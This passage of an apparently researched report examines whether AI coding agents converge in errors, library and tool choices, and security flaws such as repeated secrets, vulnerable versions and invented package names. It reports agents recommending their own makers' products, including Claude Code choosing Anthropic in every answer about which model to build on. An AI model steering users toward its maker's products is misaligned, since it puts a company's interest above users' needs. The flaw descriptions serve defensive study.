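There is similar evidence in the code itself. Nogueira and colleagues drew their problems from the PROBE benchmark, and *PROBE* (2026) reports that more accurate models write code closer to human reference solutions. If strong models all move towards the same reference solutions, their code should also become more alike and less like that of weak models.

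The overlap score also has a lower maximum when one program fails far more tests than the other. Suppose a strong model's program fails one of ten tests, and a weak model's program fails eight, including that one. Their failures overlap as much as they can, but the expected overlap is already 1 × 8 / 10 = 0.8, so the score is only (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.5. Two programs that both fail the same single test score 3. The formula corrects for the overlap expected by chance, but not for the lower maximum. If strong models' faulty programs tend to fail fewer tests, their failures will look distinctive next to those of weak models even when they aren't.

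In the exam studies, wrong answer keys make accurate models appear to share errors, because their correct answers are marked wrong. This happens less with contest problems, because human reference solutions determine the expected outputs. The exam studies also distinguish between two models giving the same wrong answer and giving different wrong answers, whereas Nogueira and colleagues count every input on which both programs fail, even if their wrong outputs differ.

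Much of the conflict may therefore come from the measurements and from which models the researchers compared. The finding by Nogueira and colleagues is a good reason to expect strong and weak models to fail differently, but not to expect the best models from several companies to fail independently, and those are the models someone building a reliable system would want to combine.

Engineers faced the same uncertainty long before language models. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, asked whether the work that makes each component more reliable removes shared faults as readily as faults unique to one component. Shared faults might instead be different in kind and survive, making up a growing proportion of the remaining failures. He found little hard evidence either way. Knight and Leveson had suggested that compilers and tests may catch one programmer's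 random slips more easily than misconceptions that many programmers share, which would favor the second outcome.

Coding agents could follow this pattern, since they compile and test their code as they work. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that stronger models make fewer low-level errors, so logical errors and misunderstandings make up a larger share of the remaining bugs. The circle bug is an example. Programs with this bug ran without crashing and passed 200 random tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fairly capable model, wrote one of them. But a survey of bug types doesn't show whether different models make the same logical errors, and the eleven flawless Codex programs show that a common bug need not be universal.

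A better test would give models of similar accuracy several attempts at each of many specifications, record each wrong output, and have people write programs for the same specifications. Comparing pairs of strong models with pairs of weak ones would show whether shared errors increase with capability, and the human programs would show how many of those errors come from the problems themselves.

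## Which tools and libraries coding agents choose

Most engineering choices have several acceptable answers, unlike contest problems, which have a correct output for every input. An online shop, for example, could store its orders in any of a dozen databases. A coding agent's default pick is the tool or library it chooses when the prompt names none. If agents from different companies have the same default picks, much new software will depend on the same few components.

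### Popular libraries and Python

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from six companies, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 Coder. The models answered prompts directly rather than working as agents in a project. The researchers gave them 525 short Python tasks and asked for code that used an external library (a package of ready-made code that doesn't come with Python). The prompts never named a library from the reference solution.

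In a study by Twist and colleagues, all eight models most often used the same three libraries, which were NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. The study reports that for up to 45% of the tasks where models imported NumPy, the reference solution didn't. The researchers call this overuse, though code that differs from the reference isn't necessarily worse.

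Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, which the researchers consider a lack of diversity. But the benchmark's reference solutions used just 34, so the models were about as varied as the benchmark allowed. The choice between rival libraries is better evidence of convergence. In computation tasks, the models used pandas in 58% of cases and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions and a faster-growing following.

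The models also wrote the first code for five Python projects, 100 times each. All eight used SQLAlchemy for the database project in at least 99% of responses. For deep learning, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch, while the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models always used TensorFlow.

The researchers also let the models choose the programming language for five other projects, all of a kind for which Python is usually too slow or otherwise unsuitable, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model ever used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. Seven of the eight models wrote the trading platform mostly in Python. For the concurrent web server, five models preferred JavaScript, two Python and one Go.

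When Twist and colleagues asked the same models to rank languages for these projects, only 7 of the 40 top recommendations matched the language the model used most. The preference for Python therefore looks more like a habit of code generation than a shared judgement that Python is best.

Preferring a familiar library can be sensible if the model writes better code with it. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the quality of code that six models wrote using 170 libraries. About 11% of the pairs of similar libraries differed significantly in code quality, and the better library often depended on the model. The paper's headline difference of 84% comes from a single pair of map-processing programs written by GPT-4o. On repeated runs of the same prompts, the difference was at most about 20%.

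### Claude Code and Codex on the same questions

The most direct comparisons of agents come from Amplifying, a firm that studies coding agents and sells products to the makers of developer tools. Its customers want agents to recommend their tools, so the firm benefits if the agents' choices seem important.

For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) collected 2,430 responses from Claude Code in February 2026, using three Claude models, four small projects and 100 open-ended questions such as "i need a database, what should i use". Claude Code chose GitHub Actions in 94% of its picks for automated testing and release, and Stripe in 91% of its picks for payments. In 12% of the responses with a clear pick, it wrote the feature itself instead of choosing an existing tool. The three models shared a top choice in 18 of 20 categories when compared within the same programming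 ecosystem, but Anthropic built all three, so this is weak evidence about convergence between companies.

A month later, *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared Claude Code running Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3. Both agents answered 60 questions in 12 categories, three times each, in up to five projects, which gave 1,452 usable picks. The agents had the same most common answer in 7 of the 12 categories. That answer was custom code in six of the seven and Grafana, a tool for searching logs, in the other.

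A shared top choice can overstate agreement because each agent may pick it only a small share of the time. For content management systems, custom code was the top choice for both agents, with 24% of Codex's picks and 33% of Claude's. If we draw one pick at random from each agent, both will be custom code only about 8% of the time (0.24 × 0.33).

The label "custom code" also covers many different designs, so it can hide both similarities and differences between the agents' solutions. When Ong asked the agents to add controls on what different users of a project could do, both wrote their own system with the same four roles (owner, admin, member and viewer). But Codex added a demonstration sign-in based on cookies, while Claude left a placeholder for sign-in and defined 17 separate permissions.

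### How often two picks match

A better measure is the chance that a random pick from one agent matches a random pick from the other, calculated from the two agents' shares in the same way as the observed agreement in CAPA. Amplifying published these shares for text messages and push notifications:

| Pick | Codex | Claude | Chance that both pick it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twilio | 25% | 59% | 14.8% |
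| Custom code | 27% | 16% | 4.3% |
| Firebase Cloud Messaging | 13% | 15% | 2.0% |
| web-push | 8% | 8% | 0.6% |
| OneSignal | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| AWS SNS | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Novu | 0% | 3% | 0% |

In total, a pick by Codex and a pick by Claude match about 22% of the time. The same calculation gives 21% for two picks by Codex and 40% for two picks by Claude. Codex therefore matches Claude about as often as it matches itself, even though the two have different top choices. Codex spreads its picks over several services, and Claude's top choice, Twilio, is a close second for Codex.

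This was one of five categories in which the top choices differed. The published shares give these results for all five:

| Category | Codex and Claude | Two Codex picks | Two Claude picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and notifications | 22% | 21% | 40% |
| Search | 23% | 23% | 30% |
| Scheduled tasks | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| JavaScript runtime and tools | 16% | 32% | 44% |
| Edge computing (running code close to users) | 11% | 31% | 16% |

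For search, the two agents had different top choices only because each chose custom code and PostgreSQL's built-in search almost equally often. They differed more clearly on JavaScript runtimes (the programs that execute JavaScript code), where two choices by the same agent matched at least twice as often as choices by different agents.

All these percentages combine picks from different projects. Two random picks may come from a Python project and a Ruby project, which need different tools, so the percentages understate how often the agents agree on the same question in the same project.

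### How the existing project changes the pick

This effect can be large for scheduled tasks. In a project built with the web framework Next.js, Codex chose Vercel Cron 80% of the time and Claude chose it 93% of the time. Two random picks in that project would both be Vercel Cron about 75% of the time, whereas two random picks across all projects would match 10% of the time. In the Python project, Claude chose APScheduler 93% of the time, while Codex most often chose the operating system's own scheduler, at 33%.

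Agents seem to agree most when a framework has an established tool for the job. In the Ruby on Rails project, both agents mostly chose Rack::Attack to limit how often users can send requests and Pundit to control access. Codex chose each library 80% of the time, and Claude 73%. Across all projects, custom code was the most common choice in both categories, so the combined results hid the strong agreement on these two libraries.

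Some of Ong's per-project figures for Claude don't fit the overall totals. For access control, they imply that custom code made up at most 72% of Claude's picks, but the published total is 81%. The strong preferences in particular projects are probably real, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

Existing projects matter even more in everyday use, because they usually have their libraries already. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by the agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Copilot. Only 1.3% added a library the project didn't already use.

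The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. Twist and Zhang contrast this with the narrow choices of plain models, but the comparison overstates how varied the agents' own choices were, because the pull requests came from 1,832 projects, whose human developers had already chosen many of the libraries. The new dependencies that agents added were also varied, with 1,119 different ones in 2,128 additions, but much of this variety came from a few pull requests that set up whole new projects.

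### Agents from three companies

Twist and Zhang's peer-reviewed study covers agents from several companies but combines their results, so it can't show whether those agents make the same choices. The closest test is another Amplifying survey, *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*. Ong and Vikati (2026) gave the same 60 questions to Claude Sonnet 5, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each running in its own company's agent. They asked each question twice in English and twice in Chinese, in two to five projects.

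In English, each pair of agents made the same top pick for 59% to 63% of question-project combinations, and all three agreed on 47%. When Ong and Vikati ran each agent twice, Claude repeated its top pick 79% of the time, Kimi 70% and GLM 65%. Replacing GLM with Kimi therefore changed the top pick only slightly more often than running GLM again. Claude was more consistent, so its differences from the other two are less likely to be random variation.

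Coding agents can agree completely when a question has specific requirements. Two questions asked for specialised kinds of database, one of them a distributed database compatible with MySQL. All three agents recommended TiDB in all 48 responses, in both languages. Stripe appeared in every English answer about payments. Ong and Vikati didn't put these questions to human developers, who might well have chosen Stripe too.

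The language of the question changed many picks. When Ong and Vikati asked in Chinese, agreement between pairs of agents fell to 45–52%. The share of answers that recommended at least one domestic Chinese provider rose from about 1% to 24% for Claude, from 1% to 33% for Kimi and from 3% to 49% for GLM. Many answers gave separate advice for users in China, where some Western services don't work, and users elsewhere. All requests came from addresses in the United States, so the agents evidently inferred from the language where the users might be.

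Ong and Vikati also checked whether Kimi and GLM resembled Claude in particular, as they might after distillation of the kind Anthropic has alleged. They selected 48 combinations of question and project for which Claude Code and Codex had given stable but different answers in March. Kimi matched Claude 22 times and Codex 18 times, while GLM matched Claude 11 times and Codex 14 times. Neither result differs significantly from an even split, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference, and Claude may have changed in the four months between the surveys.

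### Tools that the agents' makers own

Anthropic bought Bun, a JavaScript runtime, in December 2025. OpenAI owns Statsig, a service for testing new features on some users before releasing them to everyone. Ong included the relevant categories in the March comparison for this reason:

| Tool | Owner | Claude's picks | Codex's picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Anthropic | 63% | 13% |
| Statsig | OpenAI | 0% | 27% |

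Both agents knew of the rival company's tool but usually put another option first. Codex mentioned Bun in 73% of its answers about runtimes, and Claude mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers about feature testing. Ong warns that these findings are only correlations. The amount of documentation, the training data or the agent's built-in instructions could produce the same pattern without any intention to promote a tool.

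There are other reasons to be cautious about attributing these differences to the acquisitions. Twilio, which neither company had acquired, had a larger difference between Claude (59%) and Codex (25%) than Statsig did, although Bun had the largest of any tool in the study. Kimi and GLM also recommended Statsig in 17% to 24% of their answers about feature testing, but those questions were selected because Claude and Codex disagreed on them. The training data for Opus 4.6 ended in August 2025, before Anthropic bought Bun. Anthropic could still have favoured Bun in other ways, such as through Claude Code's instructions.

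Some of the difference may come from how Ong classified the answers. In one published example, a user asked for a faster runtime for a Next.js project. Codex advised keeping Node.js, the standard runtime, and installing packages with Bun or a similar tool. Claude recommended Bun but added that the Next.js server would still run on Node.js. The advice is nearly the same, but Ong recorded Codex's answer as Node.js and Claude's as Bun.

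The clearest preference for a maker's own product appeared when Ong and Vikati asked coding agents which language model to build on. Claude Code recommended Anthropic in all 60 of its answers, 30 in English and 30 in Chinese. Kimi and GLM never recommended their own makers in English, but did so in 57% and 48% of their Chinese answers, respectively. Kimi's most common pick in English was Anthropic. The researchers couldn't see the instructions that each company gives its agent, so the preference may come from those instructions rather than the model.

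Ownership also doesn't fully explain an earlier finding. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) compared the cloud services that seven models used in generated code. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash used Google's services 2.43 times as often as Amazon's, but Meta's Llama 3.1 also used Google's services significantly more often than Amazon's. In speech recognition, more than 78% of the programs from all seven models relied on Google.

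### When web search overrides memory

A coding agent can choose tools and libraries using information it looks up, as well as what its model learned in training. Ong examined a copy of Claude Code's software in *Claude Code's Search Stack* and found that the agent can search the web, read a particular page, or use external search tools and a browser that the user has connected.

The attack on Axios, a JavaScript library, was in the news on March 31, 2026, seven months after the training data for Opus 4.6 ended. The model could therefore avoid the compromised library only if Claude Code looked up current information or the user supplied it.

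Search may also explain some of the differences between Claude Code and Codex, because Codex may have read newer documentation. Many of the Codex answers that Ong published cite current web pages, while the corresponding Claude answers list no sources. For edge computing, Codex chose Cloudflare and cited Vercel's documentation, which now recommends moving many such workloads elsewhere. Claude chose Vercel without citing a source.

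Ong examined the software rather than records of real use, so the analysis doesn't show how often each route determines an agent's choice. Web search could make agents' choices more alike if they read the same pages, or less alike if only some of them search. In the July survey, Kimi had no web access but agreed with Claude and GLM at least as often as those two agreed with each other. Running each agent with search on and off would test the effect of search more directly.

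### Changes between model generations

Default picks can also change quickly between models from the same company. In the February survey's Next.js project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, a database library, 79% of the time. Opus 4.5 chose the newer Drizzle 60% of the time, and Opus 4.6 chose it every time. For background jobs in Python, the long-established library Celery fell from 100% of picks with Sonnet 4.5 to zero with Opus 4.6.

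Ong and Vikati suggest that newer training data caused this shift towards newer tools. But Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, lists the same training cutoff, August 2025, for all three models, so newer data can't easily explain the shift. The models may instead differ in how their training data was selected or in their post-training.

The July report repeated the February questions with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in January 2026. Custom code made up 21.4% of Fable's picks and 20.5% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. The change was largest for caches, which store recently used data for quick access. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable wrote one in 57% of its answers.

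Fable and Opus 4.8 come from the same company and have training data that ends in the same month, but they don't always choose the same tools. They agreed 95% of the time on whether to write custom code or use an existing tool, but only 80% of the time on the exact choice. For a component library in one project, for example, Fable used Mantine while Opus 4.8 recommended shadcn/ui.

Fable still refers to popular tools even as custom code becomes more common. In about a third of its custom solutions, it named a product that could replace its code later, and in all 16 of its hand-written caches it named Redis, the established choice. Amplifying counted how often the agents wrote their own code but didn't measure how similar that code was. Agents that no longer share a caching library could still write nearly identical caches with the same flaws.

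## Repeated flaws in AI-generated software

AI-written software may have more flaws than software written by people, and its flaws may more often be the same from one program to the next. Only the second worry concerns convergence, and either could be true without the other. For example, AI-written programs could be safer than human-written ones on average but share a flaw that makes them all fail at once.

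Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw in their software. On average, ten firms have one, whether or not the flaws are related. If the flaws are independent, the number of affected firms is between 4 and 17 about 97% of the time. If the only possible flaw is one that all the firms share, there is a 99% chance that no firm is affected and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. Even a correlation of 0.1 between firms raises the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, from about 3 firms to about 32.

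Each firm's risk is 1% whether or not other firms share its flaws, so it has little reason to check whether they do. Shared flaws matter more to insurers and repair teams, who would face all the failures at once, and to attackers, who could reuse one attack on every firm.

### Whether AI-written code has more flaws

Researchers find many flaws in AI-written code but rarely have people write the same programs for comparison. In *SecReason* (2026), between 13% and 36% of the working programs that models wrote for one set of tasks failed security tests. In *Broken by Default* (2026), Blain and Noiseux report flaws in 55.8% of 3,500 programs by seven models, but all their prompts concerned security-critical jobs, and their firm makes the tool that detected the flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a study that found at least 62% of 331,000 C programs vulnerable. These rates evidently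 depend on the tasks and the detection method, and they don't show how people would have done on the same tasks.

In a 2023 user study by Perry and colleagues, participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly more vulnerabilities than those without one, according to Blain and Noiseux. That assistant is several generations old, though, and some classic flaws have since become rarer. For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the security firm Invicti generated 20,656 web apps with models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The apps had far fewer SQL injection flaws, which let attackers run database commands through a form field, than the researcher expected. It is therefore unclear whether current models write less secure code than people do.

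### Repeated secrets and insecure patterns

Some of the Invicti apps contained the same secrets. Many websites give each user who logs in a signed token that states the user's role. The website signs the token with a secret key, so anyone who knows the key can forge a token that names them as an administrator. The string "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 of the apps, or 5.7%, and several models had used it. Properly generated random keys almost never repeat, so chance can't explain the result.

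However, much of the repetition was specific to individual models. GPT-5's most common secret was "supersecretjwt", and each model had its own most common login details, such as admin@example.com with the password "password". Invicti attributes this to secrets in the models' training data. The prompts had asked for production-ready apps, though a developer might still replace such placeholders before launch. Invicti sells security scanners, and its scanner now tries the common secrets and logins.

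Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, tested how predictable a model's flaws are. They generated web apps with six models and recorded which security warnings tended to accompany which visible features, such as a login form or a file upload. They then used each model's record to predict the warnings for new apps by the same model from their visible features alone. With the code scanner Semgrep, the predictions included at least one actual warning for 72.5% of apps, compared with 20.3% for the same number of random guesses.

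When Kordonsky and colleagues deliberately used another model's record to predict an app's warnings, the share they predicted fell by 16.4 percentage points, or a factor of 1.36, which implies a drop from about 62% to 46%. So roughly three quarters of the predictive power carried over between models, and the rest was specific to the model. Some of what carried over may come from the features themselves, since people also tend to make certain mistakes in login forms. Some warnings were also false alarms, as a manual check found that 74% of a sample of Semgrep's warnings were correct.

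A smaller study shows how this kind of overlap can be overstated. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each write three office scripts, then asked Claude Code to list up to five vulnerabilities in each script. They found 17 kinds of vulnerability, nine of which appeared in code from all three assistants. But Claude Code returned 45 findings for the nine scripts, the maximum of five for each, so the similar totals for the three assistants may reflect the limit. Using a single reviewer could also inflate the overlap, because a reviewer that checks every script for the same problems will tend to report them in code from all three assistants.

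Blain and Noiseux describe a more specific flaw that all seven models they tested produced. A C program storing n four-byte whole numbers usually requests n × 4 bytes of memory. In 32-bit arithmetic, results that reach 2³² start again from zero. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the program requests only 4 bytes, enough for one number, and then writes more than a billion numbers. A simple check on n prevents this, but none of the models included it consistently. In a smaller test with five models, an instruction to write secure code made almost no difference to memory flaws.

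Most C code on the web also lacks the check, according to Blain and Noiseux, so the models may have learned a common human habit. The flaw is less dangerous than their proofs suggest, because most current computers use 64-bit sizes, which a 32-bit count can't overflow in this way. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) likewise names training data as the most plausible source of the weaknesses that different models share. That explanation is reasonable, but the shared weaknesses alone can't establish it, because programmers working independently would also omit a check that is easy to forget.

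Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) report in *SPLASH* that insecure solutions often recur when a model answers the same task repeatedly, so asking it for another attempt may not produce secure code.

### Outdated library versions

A program that relies on external libraries often states which version of each it needs, and older versions can have publicly known vulnerabilities. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on PinTrace, a set of 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow, and asked them to write a version number next to each library. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks involved at least one version with a known vulnerability.

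These figures overstate the models' responsibility. If a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the newest release, which can also have known vulnerabilities. When they asked for a separate list of required libraries instead, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6% of libraries, but 28% of its tasks still involved a vulnerability. PinTrace is also limited to libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability.

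The evidence that the models choose the same versions is stronger:

| Library | Most common version | Share of stated versions, all models |
|---|---|---|
| requests | 2.31.0 | 75% |
| djangorestframework | 3.14.0 | 73% |
| numpy | 1.24.3 | 43% |
| django | 4.2.0 | 43% |

Two randomly chosen answers about requests would give the same version at least 56% of the time (0.75²), although the library has had more than 50 releases. The most common versions of requests and djangorestframework both have known vulnerabilities, and at least nine of the ten models used each. The study's finding that all ten models converged on django 6.0.1, with 400 uses, most likely comes from the researchers' rule for missing versions. Django 6.0.1 came out in January 2026, after nearly all the models' training data ended.

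The typical version that a model chose was released 9 to 31 months before its training data ended. Wang and colleagues suggest that older releases have had more time to accumulate mentions in documentation and code. This would make every model trained on the web favour the same releases. Human developers also copy version numbers from old tutorials, and the study doesn't compare the models' choices with theirs.

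Some of the shared choices can't have been copied. Three models repeatedly specified opencv-python 4.8.0, a version that never existed. The package's real version numbers have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74. Six models specified numpy 2.2.5, which came out after their training data supposedly ended. Wang and colleagues think the models extrapolated from the numbering pattern. But the end dates may be wrong, since the researchers got several of them by asking the models.

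Telling the models to choose safe versions didn't help much, but supplying suitable versions from an outside source greatly reduced the number of vulnerabilities.

### Invented package names

Models sometimes tell users to install a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name, and users who follow the advice may then install it. If several models invent the same name, one malicious package can reach users of all of them.

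*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models on about 40,000 Python and JavaScript prompts each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. In a 2024 study with the same prompts, the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, out of 2,282 different invented names in total. Those 104 are less than 5% of the names but account for 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages (2,699 of 6,363). The share of names better measures how similar the models' full lists are, while the share of mentions is closer to what an attacker would care about.

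The overlap between pairs of models (names that both invented, divided by names that either invented) averaged 0.22. It was highest for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.34. The overlap between the two Claude models was only 0.18, nearly the lowest, so coming from the same company doesn't explain the overlap here. Churilov can't tell whether it comes from shared training data or from models extending the same naming conventions.

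Many of the 104 names are easy mistakes, and 54 differ from a real package's name by a single character. Others probably arise because a Python library's name in code can differ from the name used to install it. An earlier version of Churilov's study counted 26 such names as inventions, although the models had used them correctly. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), which tested models that run on a user's own computer, found that about half of the names its software flagged as invented did exist in Python's package registry. The most common was "pil", which the models confused with the image library Pillow.

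Models also invent package names when they write Rust. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports four recurring patterns in these names. Packages and modules (sections within a package) look alike in Rust code, so a model can mistake a module of the standard library for a separate package. People learning Rust may well make the same mistake. Different models invented packages at similar rates, but that doesn't show they invented the same ones.

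Attackers have made little visible use of invented names so far. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names, or about 1%, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware that the registries had removed.

### Whether AI reviewers miss the same flaws

A shared flaw does less harm if another model catches it before release, but *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a second reviewer adds little if it tends to miss the same flaws as the first.

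In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had several models look for them. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their correct findings, while two reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

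The mixed pair still missed more errors than two independent reviewers would have. Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If they had missed errors independently, they would have had about 54 misses in common, but they had 65. This may be because some errors were harder to find than others. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4's skill rather than from using different models. According to Song's logs, Claude inserted the errors deliberately, and a model might recognise those more easily than mistakes it makes without noticing.

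Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used the models' own mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solved 116 contest problems and reviewed the solutions without running them. The table shows the share of correct final programs:

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

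In this experiment, the reviewer's skill mattered more than whether it was a different model. GPT-5.5 benefited more from Claude's review than from its own, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's programs worse. If shared blind spots were the main problem, both models should have benefited more from the other's review. GPT-5.5 also corrected 21 of its own 33 failed programs, though it broke six that had worked.

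Models can often recognise flaws in their own code when asked. Blain and Noiseux showed five models 89 of their own flawed programs, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. But the experiment included no safe programs, so it did not test whether the models would also call safe code vulnerable.

Newer models are poor at telling good code from bad in real projects. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 whether finished code was correct. They were right only 53% of the time. If every reviewer does little better than chance, switching to another company's model can't help much. When coding agents got a plain message that an outside test had failed, and one attempt at repair after each failure, they completed 59% of 20-request projects, up from 51%.

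Automated tests have a similar weakness when a model writes them after seeing the code. In Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), *On the risk of coding before testing*, five models wrote tests for faulty programs. The tests exposed about 14% of the faults when the models had seen the faulty code and 25% when they had seen only the task description. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug. Many of the others treated the buggy behaviour as correct.

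The models were the same in both cases, so the difference between 14% and 25% comes from seeing the code. Writing the tests first would therefore avoid part of the problem without a second model. The undetected faults could reflect misunderstandings that the code's author and the tester share, but Konstantinou and colleagues selected faults that were hard to expose.

### How often people repeat flaws

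Programmers made the same mistakes long before language models existed, as the 1986 experiment with students showed. They also copy flawed code from one another. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Felix Fischer and colleagues examined 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of them. Of those apps, 97.9%, or nearly 200,000, contained at least one insecure snippet.

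Predictable passwords also predate AI-generated software. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying about 60 default logins. The repeated secrets in Invicti's apps are worrying, but they don't show that AI has made the problem worse. To show that, we would need evidence that two AI-written apps share a flaw more often than two human-written apps built for the same purpose.

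Shared libraries are the most important source of common flaws in human-written software. Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events, had a flaw called Log4Shell that became public in December 2021. If a program recorded specially written text, Log4j could download and run an attacker's code. The flaw affected a huge number of systems at once, including many whose owners didn't know they used Log4j.

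The advantage of a shared library is that its maintainers can fix a flaw once for everybody. Log4j's maintainers released a first fix within days, but needed several more releases to close related holes. Every user still had to install the update, and a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

Flaws that models repeat in newly written code may be harder to fix. The missing memory check that Blain and Noiseux describe appears in many separate programs, often with different variable names. No one has a list of these programs, and no maintainer can send an update to all of them. This matters more as coding agents write more of their own components instead of using established ones. Training a new model to avoid a known flaw doesn't repair the programs that earlier models wrote.

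Repetition can still help defenders, because once Invicti knew the common secrets, it could test any website for them. Attackers can run the same test, so the benefit depends on who checks first.

### Monoculture

In a monoculture, many users depend on the same or very similar systems. The usual warning comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop if every field has the same variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, firms rank job applicants with either a shared algorithm or their own separate judgement. Even if the algorithm is more accurate for each firm, hiring can be worse overall when all the firms use it.

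Suppose two firms, in random order, each hire one applicant from a pool of two good ones and one bad one. A firm using its own judgement ranks the bad applicant first 30% of the time and last otherwise. The algorithm always ranks a good applicant first, but ranks the bad one second 55% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, the first to choose always hires well. The second has to take the next name on the same list, which is the bad applicant 55% of the time, so each firm's average risk of a bad hire is 27.5%. If both use their own judgement, the first firm hires badly 30% of the time and the second 21% (0.7 × 0.3), for an average of 25.5%. Both firms would therefore do better without the algorithm, but they end up using it because a firm that gave it up while the other kept it would see its own risk rise to 30%.

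This result applies only partly to software, because firms compete for applicants, whereas any number of them can use the same library. In both cases, though, the best choice for one firm can differ from the best choice for all of them. Suppose a new coding model cuts each firm's risk of a serious flaw from 1% to 0.5%, but gives all 1,000 firms the same flaw when it fails. The average number of firms affected falls from ten to five. If total damage grows in proportion to that number, the switch is clearly good. If it grows with the square of the number, because repair teams and backup services are overwhelmed, the expected damage is about 45 times higher than it was when the flaws were independent.

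Real incidents offer little evidence about the size of this risk. In 2025, Matt Palmer examined 1,645 apps built with Lovable, a service that creates apps from written requests, and found 170 whose missing or inadequate database access rules let outsiders read private data. The same flaw recurred across these AI-written apps, but they all came from one company's product, and Palmer found exposed data rather than evidence of a mass attack.

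No published investigation appears to have traced a breach to a flaw shared by models from different companies. Kahn and Hastings noted in July 2026 that there were still few reports of company breaches caused by any AI-written code. Such cases would be hard to recognise, since investigators often can't tell who or what wrote a piece of code. The malware that Churilov found under an invented package name comes closest to such a case, but it isn't known whether the attacker chose the name because models suggest it, or whether anyone installed the package on a model's advice.

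## What agreement in engineering choices can reveal

Two coding agents that pick the same design may both have found the best one, or they may have learned the same habit from the same source. Their agreement favours whichever explanation would have made it more likely.

Suppose five designs work equally well. Two unrelated agents that each pick one at random will match with probability 0.2. If agents with a shared source would match with probability 0.8, a match favours a shared source by a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. If only one design works, competent agents will choose it with or without a shared source. The ratio is then 1, so a match is no evidence about whether the agents share a source.

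A ratio of 4 is modest evidence. If the odds of a shared source were 1 to 10 beforehand, they rise to 4 to 10, a probability of 29%. Ten independent matches would multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, about a million. But engineering choices often come in bundles. An agent that hosts a website on Vercel will tend to use Vercel's scheduler too, so ten matches may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

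Equally good designs also aren't equally popular. If 70% of engineers use one of the five and the rest split evenly over the other four, two unrelated engineers match 51% of the time (0.7² + 4 × 0.075²), which lowers the ratio from 4 to about 1.6. The agents' unanimous choice of TiDB as a distributed database compatible with MySQL is likewise weak evidence of common ancestry, because few well-known products fit that description. The secret "supersecretkey", which several models put in their web apps, is better evidence because almost any string would have worked, but it doesn't show whether the models got it from a human tutorial or another model.

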